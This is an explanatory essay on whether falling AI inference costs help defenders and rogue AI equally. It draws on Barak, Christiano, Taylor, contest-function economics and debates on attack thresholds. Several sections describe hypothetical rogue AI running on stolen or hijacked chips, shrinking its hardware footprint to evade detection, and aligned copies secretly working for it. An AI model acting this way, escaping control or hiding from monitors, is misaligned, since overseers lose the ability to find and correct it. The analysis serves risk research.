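# Do Cheaper AI Copies Help Defenders and Rogue AI Equally?

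## What cheaper inference changes

Running an AI model gets cheaper every year, so the same computer chips can do more AI work. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how this affects safety. They worry about *rogue AI*, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and outside their control. The *defenders* are the people and institutions working to prevent or limit harm, along with the *aligned AI* they use for that work, meaning AI that does what its legitimate operators intend. Both sides would need chips to run on, and one reason for comfort has been that the rogue side would probably have very few.

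### Inference, tokens and copies

In training, a developer adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, using huge quantities of data. *Inference* is running the finished model. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks of a few letters or a short word each, and companies charge by the million tokens. An AI working on a long job, such as searching a program for security flaws, produces tokens the whole time, because it reasons, writes code and issues commands in tokens.

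The weights are a file, and one set of chips can run many instances from the same file at once. A *copy* is one running instance doing one stream of work, and a side's *fleet* is all the copies it runs at the same time. The size of a fleet comes from a division:

> copies = tokens per second the hardware can produce ÷ tokens per second one working copy uses

If a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each copy uses 40, the chip can run 50 copies, and a thousand such chips can run 50,000. An operator could instead run 25 copies per chip at 80 tokens a second and get the same total work. On long jobs a chip may run fewer copies, because each copy keeps its own record of the job in the chip's memory, which can fill up before the chip reaches its full speed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions"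 of copies of it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) takes this estimate as a starting point.

### Why scarce chips would hold a rogue AI back

Suppose an AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's data center, or a criminal group steals them and then loses control of the system. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running them costs as much as it would cost anyone else. According to the compute-scarcity argument, this limits what a rogue AI could do. Legitimate companies and governments hold most of the world's AI chips, so a rogue AI would have only what it could steal, rent or hijack. With few chips, it could run only a few copies, or somewhat more at a slower speed. A fleet that small could not do much research, attack many targets or earn much money before somebody noticed it.

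Ord makes a similar argument about theft. If a model needs heavy computation at the time of use to perform well, a thief still has to pay for that computation, so the stolen weights are worth less. He makes an exception for somebody who wants strong performance on only a handful of tasks, such as finding the information needed to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, because that doesn't require running many copies. Scarce computation therefore limits how much work a rogue AI can do, but it protects much less against a single dangerous task.

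A rogue AI could loosen the limit by getting more chips, but chips cost money, take time to arrive and draw power, and sellers and cloud companies keep records of their customers. An *inference efficiency gain*, a cut in the computing work needed to get the same output from a model of given ability, avoids these obstacles. It lets an operator run more copies on hardware they already hold, whether bought, rented or stolen. If new software makes inference ten times as efficient, hijacked chips that ran 1,000 copies can run 10,000 as soon as their operator installs it, with no purchase for anyone to spot. The scarcity argument therefore weakens, at a rate that depends on how often such gains occur.

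### How fast the cost is falling

A model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Published estimates of how fast prices are falling range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year because researchers measured different things.

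Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, chose a score on each of six *benchmarks* (standard tests of skills such as knowledge, mathematics and coding) and followed the price per token of the cheapest model that reached it. At MIT's FutureTech group, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead priced the whole run of a benchmark, so a model that uses more tokens counts as more expensive. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index, which covers the whole range of models on sale and adjusts their list prices for ability. Epoch AI's 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, follows the cheapest way to reach a given score and counts the tokens used, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes.

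| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Price per token of the cheapest model at a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
| Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware | Cost per question by the cheapest route to a given score | From 2023 | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark, best-value models only | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
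| Zhu | List price per token at constant ability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7x (a 40% fall) |

Token use accounts for part of the spread. Epoch AI's first estimate left out reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and so can be cheap per token but expensive per question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the earlier data as not "ideal evidence", for this reason and because developers may train models toward popular benchmarks. It estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. One of its examples comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the saving was about threefold in eight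 months, or around fivefold a year.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman found a similar pattern over time, with the cost of a given score falling on average 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports.

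Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that their figure is lower than Epoch AI's because their data start in 2024 and miss the unusual early years. But when Epoch AI's researchers dropped data from before January 2024, the median fall in price rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Zhu's figure is low partly because a price index describes the whole market, and a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model does better than the market. This explains only part of the gap, since even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only about 37% to 57% a year. The index also did not fall between January and July 2026. Price per completed task would be a more useful number here, and an early version of the paper reported a result for it. Zhu has since withdrawn that result because the token counts behind it came from a single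 measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data are not enough to tell whether the price rose or fell.

Studies that track the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score seem the better guide to how many copies can run, since anyone with limited chips will look for the model that gets the most work out of them. Those that also count tokens estimate that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. But all of the studies rely on benchmarks, and a model that developers tuned to a test may be worse at real work than its score suggests.

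### Why a lower price is not the same as higher efficiency

The price of using AI depends on how much computing a job takes, what chip time costs and the seller's profit margin. A fall in any of these makes AI cheaper to buy, but only a fall in the computing needed lets people run more copies on chips they already have.

Margins are hard to see from outside. Epoch AI did not model them in its first estimate and found no clear evidence that they explained the price drop. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that prices may have fallen steeply at first because the first company to reach a new level of ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, some of the decline reflects competition. Zhu's index uses list prices, so it would miss any change in discounts to large customers.

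New chips also account for part of the drop in inference costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) summarizes research finding that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the processors that run most AI, doubled about every two years, or rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This helps whoever buys the new chips, but not a rogue AI still running on old ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, reasoning that competition keeps prices for these close to the cost of running them. The price of a given score still fell about 4.6-fold a year. After they removed the improvement in chips, a fall of about threefold a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms in a broad sense. That estimate is loose, with 90% intervals running from roughly 1.4 to 7.9,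 but it is the most relevant of these numbers to the scarcity argument. At threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years.

A rogue AI would get some of these savings more easily than others. Epoch AI lists several sources. Better serving software, such as methods that compress the memory each copy needs, can often run an existing model more cheaply. Other savings come from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, or from models trained to reason in fewer words. To benefit from those, whoever has the chips must obtain or make the new model.

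### When newer models use more tokens

The amount of hardware each copy needs also changes. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly raised models' ability by having them reason for longer, a practice known as *inference scaling*. A copy that needs more tokens for each step of useful work takes up more of the hardware. Ord considers the extreme case of a new model that reaches its ability through 100 times more inference. The same chips would then support one hundredth as many copies, or the same number working at one hundredth of the speed.

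In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. So a fleet that always runs the best model can shrink while a fleet of last year's models on the same chips grows.

How long that protection will last is disputed. Ord has argued that heavy inference will be a lasting cost. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given ability falls too fast for that. In its hypothetical example, a software job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after, if the most aggressive reductions hold. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, goes further and concludes that progress has been just as fast when spending is capped. It measures the longest task a model has a better than even chance of completing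 within a set fraction of the human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. The post grants that the long tasks models complete are probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so the cost of harder ones remains uncertain.

If Epoch AI is right, scarcity limits a rogue AI most in the months after a new level of ability first appears, when each copy is expensive to run. It limits a rogue AI less as copies at that level get cheaper, though by then the defenders may have moved on to better AI.

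### A running example

Suppose the world's hardware can run 100,000 copies of a capable model, of which 99,000 are aligned and 1,000 are rogue. Then inference becomes ten times more efficient.

| | Aligned copies | Rogue copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99 to 1 |
| After the gain | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 to 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a split. The example also assumes that all copies are equally able, that both sides get the full gain at the same time, and that neither gets new chips. In reality, the outcome would depend a good deal on who owns the hardware.

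People draw three conclusions from a table like this. According to the *symmetry argument*, both sides grow by the same factor, so their relative strength and the threat from the rogue copies stay the same. Others answer that 10,000 rogue copies are more dangerous than 1,000, even against 990,000 defenders, because some operations can't be carried out without a minimum amount of work. A third view is that growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because a defender with enough copies can eventually find and close most of the openings an attacker could use.

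## The case that only the ratio matters

People who find the constant 99-to-1 ratio reassuring think that a rogue AI's power to do harm depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has defended this view in several essays. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, two AI alignment researchers, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument.

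### Barak's argument from relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people that does not share their aims. He begins with North Korea, which is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Barak thinks a country with that arsenal might well have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today North Korea is isolated and ranks 178th in GDP per person. He concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to others, much more than on its absolute power.

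Barak then applies this to AI. If only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, he thinks we would be doomed. If many actors have superintelligent AI, the outcome depends on the balance between the aligned and the unaligned. He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, which he admits is an oversimplification. Attackers use it to do harm, defenders use it to keep people safe, and everyone else uses it for neutral purposes such as making money. The world is fairly orderly now because spending on policing, defense and other safety measures far exceeds what criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend. AI makes each unit of resources go further for attackers and defenders alike, so the present order should hold as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates.

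Barak was writing about AI in general, but his argument applies well to cheaper inference. If computing power measures intelligence, a tenfold efficiency gain has the same effect as giving each side ten times as much computing power, so each side's share of the total stays the same.

His third category changes the numbers in the running example, because most aligned copies would be doing ordinary work. If 9,000 of the 99,000 aligned copies work on defense and the rest write software or answer customers, the defenders outnumber the rogue copies by 9 to 1. After a tenfold gain the ratio is the same, 90,000 to 10,000, provided the same fraction of aligned copies works on defense. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak similarly asks for a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

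He also concedes that the ratio needed for safety could change, because intelligence might amplify attack more than defense, but he gives reasons to doubt that this would be disastrous. The amplification is finite, and the difficulty of very large attacks may rise faster than the damage they do. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. Attackers also aren't always held back by a lack of intelligence. Barak argues that in cases like Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the October 7 attacks, more intelligence would often have helped the victims most. It might also have stopped the attackers from going ahead, since such attacks usually failed to advance their goals.

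Barak pictures the damage from an attack as an S-shaped curve. Small efforts achieve little, larger ones do rapidly increasing harm, and then the curve flattens. A shift in the offense-defense balance, meaning how much effort an attacker needs relative to the defender to succeed, stretches or squeezes the effort axis. The symmetry argument therefore needs the defenders' growth to stretch the axis tenfold when the attacker makes ten times the effort, so that the damage stays the same.

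The historical examples support a weaker claim than the one Barak draws from them. Other countries can restrain North Korea partly because its government has a territory and a regime to lose, and a rogue AI spread across hijacked computers might have neither. Human groups with political aims also carried out all three attacks. Still, North Korea shows that an actor can have weapons that would once have been overwhelming and be unable to dominate because others grew stronger too.

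Barak uses the same reasoning to reject the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that at some level of technology civilization will be devastated by default. If aligned AI dominates, Barak expects it to discover dangerous technologies first, such as a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons, which would give people time to prepare. He adds that governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they can mobilize quickly. On this view the larger fleet has an advantage in time as well as strength, but only if somebody acts on its discoveries.

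### Barak's two conditions

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak expects developers to learn to build AI that follows both the words and the intent of its instructions and reports honestly on what it does. Some AI may still not be like this, and some people giving the instructions may not mean well. He believes the world can handle these exceptions as long as the vast majority of inference computing runs AI that is faithful and obedient to responsible actors, and people work to tilt the offense-defense balance toward the defender.

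He expects the first condition to hold for commercial and cultural reasons. He thinks obedient AI is so useful that it will use most inference computing in the first years or decades of very capable AI.

The second condition requires deliberate effort. People will be in a much better position if they use AI to strengthen computer security and vaccine development before others use it to attack. Barak admits that the two kinds of use overlap, since an AI that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. His position is more demanding than the bare symmetry argument because it requires people to favor defense rather than rely on equal growth to keep them safe.

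By July 2026 Barak still held this view, with qualifications. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he describes attack and defense as a game in which a much more intelligent player can predict the opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. If intelligence scales with computing power, and good actors have much more of it than bad ones and use it wisely, many situations can shift to favor defense.

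He judges computer security to be "probably defense-dominated". Developers now have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, but cheap coding would let them do both. Even a small business could afford AI agents that install patches and watch its network around the clock. But he warns that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders, so new kinds of attack could succeed in the short run. He is less sure of the balance for chemical, radiological, nuclear and especially biological weapons. He wants to restrict AI models to give people time to build other defenses, such as early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders.

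Part of this difference is stylistic, because the 2025 essay said that it left out hedges. Even so, the later essay presents the advantage of defense as something that varies by field and that people have to bring about.

### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how computing power turns into military or economic strength. Suppose rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the rogue AI does, there are 100 equally matched competitors, and each can expect 1% of the influence over the future. Together, the humans can expect 99%.

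The argument assumes that each human group can do as well as the rogue AI, and this premise needs defending. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave the premise its name. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as money or control of a company, that its holders can later use for whatever they decide they want. "Stealing" a strategy here means adopting the same methods.

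Christiano presented this as an assumption, and he discusses many ways it could fail. In the comments on the post, he explained that someone might assume it in order to argue that a particular AI design would turn out well. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that it works better as a goal, meaning that people should try to make the assumption true. Christiano agreed that this goal deserved a better name. Dai also pointed out that the claim about influence doesn't imply that the future will go well, because people might use their influence badly.

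The argument rests on a theorem from Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a *unit-sum game*, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a total of one among the players, with nobody receiving less than zero. The division may depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is *symmetric* if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would swap shares.

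Taylor considers a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. If the coalition knows the other players' strategy, it can guarantee itself at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can guarantee itself 99% of the total on average.

The proof works by imitation. Treat each copy in the running example as a player:

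1. The 1,000 rogue copies choose their actions by some strategy, which may include random choices.
2. The 99,000 aligned copies divide into 99 groups of 1,000.
3. Each group follows the rogue copies' strategy, making its own random choices independently of the others.
4. There are now 100 groups of equal size, all playing the same strategy. Because the game treats players alike, each group has the same expected share, 1%.

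The rogue copies therefore expect 1%, and the aligned copies 99%. After the tenfold gain, the groups have 10,000 members each and the shares are the same. The proof works at any scale, even in a game where a group of fewer than 5,000 players could achieve nothing alone. So anyone who thinks absolute numbers matter has to reject one of the theorem's premises. The weakest premise is that the total is fixed, because an attack that destroys cities or kills people leaves less to divide.

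Imitation also protects the majority against spying. Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Such spying would defeat some strategies that do better than imitation. In her example, a game rewards only the players who choose the most popular action. A majority that secretly agreed on a random action could take almost everything, unless the minority discovered the choice and joined in. Under imitation, each group coordinates only among its own members, so the majority needs no more secrecy or coordination than the minority has.

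The guarantee requires the majority to know what the minority is doing and be able to copy it, which Taylor calls a major problem. The best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as an actor's location, and it isn't obvious how to adapt someone else's strategy to one's own situation. A commenter also showed that the guarantee can't be improved in general, because in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the total. This hardly affects the 99% case, where a coalition slightly below 99% can still guarantee about 98.99%, but a modest majority offers much weaker protection.

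The theorem also doesn't cover harm in the meantime. A group could hold 99% of the influence over the long-run future and still suffer a terrible attack along the way, and Barak is concerned about such attacks.

### The balance as a formula

Economists study lawsuits, elections and wars with *contest success functions*, formulas that turn the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. The most common one depends on the ratio of the efforts. If A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, both measured here in copies, then

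> chance that the attack succeeds = A^r ÷ (A^r + D^r)

The exponent r measures *returns to scale*, how much a side's effective strength grows when its effort is multiplied. Doubling the number of copies doubles that strength if r = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if r = 0.8, perhaps because the extra copies repeat one another's work.

In the running example with r = 1, the attack's chance of success is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 before the gain and 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 afterward, which is 1% both times. With r = 2, it is about 0.01% both times. Any r gives the same chance before and after, because multiplying A and D by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The formula therefore expresses the symmetry argument exactly, but it is poor evidence for that argument. *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, suggests that economists probably favor the ratio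 form because this property makes it convenient.

The formula above also gives both sides the same r, though there's no strong reason to expect their values to match. As Jia and colleagues explain, effort is the product of many inputs, and the two sides may produce it differently. An attacker might use extra copies to search more programs for flaws, while a defender needs to find the flaws, fix them and persuade customers to install the fixes.

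A more general version gives each side its own exponent, rA for the attacker and rD for the defender. It is simplest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

> odds of attack success = c × A^rA ÷ D^rD

The constant c captures any advantage that one side has at a given level of effort. If an efficiency gain multiplies both efforts by g, then

> new odds = c × (gA)^rA ÷ (gD)^rD = old odds × g^(rA − rD)

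Equal growth leaves the odds unchanged only if attack and defense have the same returns to scale (rA = rD). Otherwise, it helps whichever side has the higher returns.

If g = 10, rA = 1 and rD = 0.8, the attacker's strength grows 10 times and the defender's about 6.3 times, so the odds of a successful attack rise by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. An attack that had a 10% chance of success now has about a 15% chance. To keep the old odds, the number of defenders would need to grow almost 18-fold while the number of attackers grew tenfold. In the running example, that means about 1.76 million aligned copies instead of 990,000. Barak makes the same point when he remarks that the safe ratio could change.

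A small difference between the exponents compounds with repeated gains. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. If both sides got all of that gain, these exponents would raise the attacker's odds by about 25% a year and ninefold over a decade, taking a 1% chance to about 8%. The exponents are invented for illustration, and swapping them would lower the odds by the same factors.

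Real contests can be far more lopsided than this. When people encrypt data, each bit they add to the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, but adds very little work for the defender. Four more bits more than cancel out a tenfold increase in the attacker's computing power. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak calls this example extremely lucky for defenders, and adds that nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment will grow with the resources developers put into it.

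Returns to scale may also vary with the level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models conflicts in which growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that fixed exponents can't produce.

### When the difference matters instead of the ratio

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the chance of winning might depend on the difference between the two efforts. His formula is

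> chance that the attack succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

where e is about 2.718 and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. Multiplying both efforts by ten also multiplies the gap between them by ten, which improves the chances of whichever side is larger. In terms of odds, multiplying both efforts by g raises the old odds to the power g. Odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4 when both sides double, and about 1 to 1,000 when both grow tenfold.

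The table compares the formulas for an attacker with half the defender's effort. The constants are set so that the attacker starts with a one-in-three chance under each.

| Attacker's effort against defender's | Ratio form, equal returns | Ratio form, rA = 1, rD = 0.8 | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 against 200 | 33% | 36% | 20% |
| 500 against 1,000 | 33% | 44% | 0.1% |

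Hirshleifer had two complaints about the ratio form. Under it, a side that makes no effort loses everything, however little effort its opponent makes. The formula also gives too small an advantage to an army that goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger, a change he thought made an enormous difference. He expected the ratio form to suit fights on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit fights with hiding places, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted.

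A rogue AI hiding on hijacked computers looks more like the second kind of fight. If so, equal growth would help the defenders, because they have the larger fleet. But Hirshleifer devised the formula to explain why the weaker side sometimes surrenders and why enemies sometimes stay at peace, so using it to predict what happens when both sides grow tenfold would be a stretch.

The prediction also depends on what counts as effort. Jia and colleagues show that the difference form leaves the chances unchanged if both sides add the same amount of effort, and that it turns into the ratio form if effort grows with the logarithm of some underlying quantity. Suppose each tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount of useful effort. An efficiency gain would then add the same amount of effort to both sides, so the difference form would also predict no change. The choice between the formulas therefore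 depends on how quickly extra copies become less useful, which is an empirical question.

The larger fleet won't necessarily be larger in a particular fight, either. If the 99,000 aligned copies were spread evenly over 1,000 targets, each target would have 99 defenders. A rogue fleet of 1,000 that concentrated on one target would outnumber them, and under the difference form a tenfold gain would help the attacker. The defenders could avoid this by moving copies to the target if they noticed the attack in time.

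### What the argument takes for granted

An efficiency gain leaves the danger unchanged only if both sides receive the same gain and extra copies add as much to defense as to attack. The defenders' copies must also do the work their operators think they are doing, and do it soon enough.

Equal gains are far from certain. If the rogue copies multiply by ten and the aligned ones by five, the ratio falls from 99:1 to about 50:1. The ratio could also rise, because some savings come only with new models that a rogue AI would first have to obtain. The fraction of aligned copies doing defensive work can change too. If companies used the whole gain for commercial work, 9,000 copies would still be working on defense while the rogue fleet grew to 10,000.

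People may be wrong about the ratio if some aligned copies are unreliable. If 1% of the aligned copies secretly worked for the rogue side, those 990 copies would nearly double the number of rogue copies and cut the ratio to about 49 to 1. In his 2026 essay, Barak argues that current models fail in more limited ways, for example by following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose, without conspiring toward a hidden goal. He thinks this lets developers use AI to monitor AI, though he can't rule out that more capable models will scheme.

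The formulas also compare both sides' efforts as if they happened at the same time. Suppose a rogue AI installs a tenfold improvement immediately and the defenders take three months to test and approve it. For those three months, the 99,000 aligned copies face 10,000 rogue ones, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The ratio returns to 99 to 1 once the defenders catch up, but by then the rogue AI may have done something irreversible.

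## The case that absolute numbers matter

Under the ratio formula, equal growth on both sides leaves a rogue AI's chance of success unchanged. People who doubt this usually have in mind something that 10,000 copies could do and 1,000 couldn't. Others worry that cheaper inference will make a rogue AI harder to find, or that faster technological progress will give it more ways to attack.

### Attacks with a minimum size

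Suppose a harmful operation needs a minimum number of copies working at once, called a *threshold*, and that this number is 5,000. The figure is invented, and nobody knows how many copies a serious attack would take. In the running example, the efficiency gain increases the rogue fleet from 1,000 copies to 10,000, so the operation becomes possible even though the ratio between the two sides stays at 99 to 1. Below the threshold, the ratio hardly matters, because the attack can't happen.

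A smaller fleet could often do the same work more slowly, so a threshold usually comes from a time limit. If an operation takes 15,000 copy-months of work (a copy-month is one copy working for a month) and the defenders will find and stop it after three months, it needs 5,000 copies. A fleet of 1,000 would take 15 months, and the defenders would catch it long before it finished. A fleet of 10,000 would finish in about six weeks.

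But the defenders also have ten times as many copies. If that lets them find the operation ten times faster, they will stop it after nine days, and 10,000 copies will fail just as 1,000 did. The threshold argument therefore holds only if some part of the defenders' response takes a fixed amount of time, such as getting a court order or making a repair by hand.

The argument also assumes the defenders can't usefully copy the operation. Taylor's imitation strategy still protects the majority if the operation gains money or territory, but if it releases a deadly virus, the defenders gain nothing by releasing another.

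In the comments on Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that about 50 expert biologists who wanted to do as much damage as possible could in principle build *mirror bacteria*, and that these would most likely kill the majority of humans. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognize them. Greenblatt later specified that the biologists would have ten years and substantial funding, and said that superhuman AI could probably do it faster. He also thought US intelligence agencies might find it easy to stop this particular project if they tried. Another commenter doubted that the project would work, but agreed that there are probably easier routes to a comparable weapon.

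Fifty experts working for ten years do 500 years of expert work. In principle, 1,000 equally able copies could do that in six months and 10,000 in under three weeks. In practice, the difference between those times would be much smaller, because bacteria take time to grow and the copies can't all use the same laboratory at once. The larger fleet would mainly be faster, since 1,000 copies would already be more than enough for the work.

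Barak replied that the *offense-defense ratio*, the number of defenders needed to hold off each attacker, is finite. If 50 biologists were trying to cause harm and 5,000 were trying to foresee it and prepare, he thought "we have a good shot". That is 100 defenders per attacker, almost the same as in the running example. Greenblatt agreed that the ratio is finite but thought it could be well over 100 here. He thought even 5,000 experts might not keep deaths from a well-designed mirror weapon below 30%. They could mass-produce mirror antibiotics for people, but those wouldn't save most large plants, and he knew of no clear plan for a full defense.

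If the required ratio is finite, a threshold is dangerous only in some cases. The table assumes that an attack needs at least 5,000 copies and that every aligned copy can work on defense.

| Defenders needed per attacker | Before the gain: 1,000 rogue, 99,000 aligned | After the gain: 10,000 rogue, 990,000 aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Attack impossible | Attack possible, defense strong enough |
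| 500 | Attack impossible | Attack possible, defense too weak |

In the bottom row, the 99 to 1 ratio was never safe, but nobody would have noticed before the gain because the rogue fleet was too small to test it. So growth at a constant ratio is dangerous when the ratio was already too low to stop some attack that the rogue side couldn't yet attempt. A long period without disasters is weak evidence that the ratio is high enough.

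The two also disagreed about how steeply the cost of very large attacks rises. Barak thought that killing 99% of people might be ten times harder than killing 90%. Greenblatt guessed it was twice as hard, and added that a rogue AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. If it controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of its adversaries, the survivors would hold about 0.05%, half as much as the AI, which could then outgrow them. He also questioned Barak's evidence that one huge terrorist attack is harder than many small ones. Terrorists may rarely attempt huge attacks because extra deaths do little for their goals, rather than because such attacks are harder.

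Barak conceded that surviving an attack that kills 90% of people isn't very reassuring. He said he isn't an expert in biology and doubted that intelligence is the limiting factor for attackers or defenders in that field. Neither man offered data on how the cost of an attack grows with its size, so their figures are best read as informed guesses. Greenblatt was less gloomy overall than his example suggests. He thought people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, and that defense probably isn't at a substantial disadvantage once technology reaches its limits. Reaching that point safely might take very burdensome measures, such as everyone living inside high-security biological laboratories.

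### The same work on fewer chips

A rogue AI could use a tenfold efficiency gain to do the same work on a tenth of the hardware instead of running more copies. Using less hardware could make it harder to find.

At 50 copies per chip, the figure used earlier, a 5,000-copy operation needs 100 chips. After a tenfold gain in copies per chip, it needs 10, little more than a single large server. If each chip draws about a kilowatt with its cooling, power use falls from roughly that of 80 American homes to that of eight. The operator also pays less rent and needs fewer cloud accounts, so there are fewer payments and customer checks that could expose it. A search for unusually large buyers of computing power might find the 100-chip operation but miss the 10-chip one.

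Concealment works against the symmetry argument. If the rogue AI uses the whole efficiency gain to run on less hardware, making it easier to hide, it still has 1,000 copies while the aligned fleet grows to 990,000. The ratio improves to 990 to 1, yet the defenders may be worse off because they can't use their numbers against copies they haven't found.

A larger fleet, however, is easier to detect. Ten times as many copies send ten times as many messages, try ten times as many passwords and make ten times as many mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of exposing the whole operation. The monthly chance of exposure is then about 10% for 1,000 copies and 63% for 10,000. A rogue AI therefore can't have the full benefit of both numbers and concealment. After a tenfold efficiency gain, it could run 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 on half as many chips, but its activity would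 grow fivefold.

Barak argues that someone seeking an AI's help with weapons needs to succeed only once if the AI's only defense is to refuse, but has to avoid notice every time if the company also watches for suspicious requests. He suggests that safety may eventually require more inference for monitoring than for the work itself, and cheaper inference would make that easier to afford.

Greenblatt objected that harmful requests to commercial AI services are a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. Barak answered that he had used an existing case to be concrete, and that some detection would always be necessary if a small fraction of AI is misaligned. The objection matters for a rogue AI on stolen or hijacked chips, which sends no requests to any company. Defenders would have to notice its network traffic, its spending or the damage it does, and they have less practice at that.

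### Many separate dangers

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, made a different objection to Barak's essay. He expects that once superintelligent AI exists, technology will advance as much in five years as it would have in about 100 years without AI. He expects this progress to produce many very lethal technologies, and aligned AI to fail to defend the world against at least one of them.

Scher supports the second claim by arguing that the optimist has to be right about every dangerous technology. For each one, defense must be technically possible and the defenders must have enough lead time. His candidates include nuclear and biological weapons, mirror bacteria, nanobots and *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. People have survived nuclear weapons so far, with a few very close calls. If the other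 technologies bring similar close calls, Scher thinks we probably won't survive more than a few of them, especially if they all arrive within several years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a slower version of his forecast. They expect something like a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. The pace of progress depends on the total amount of research, so a tenfold efficiency gain would bring new dangers sooner even if the ratio of aligned to rogue copies stayed the same.

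Suppose there are ten dangers, and the defense against each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten defenses hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40%.

| Chance that each defense fails | 5 dangers | 10 dangers | 20 dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

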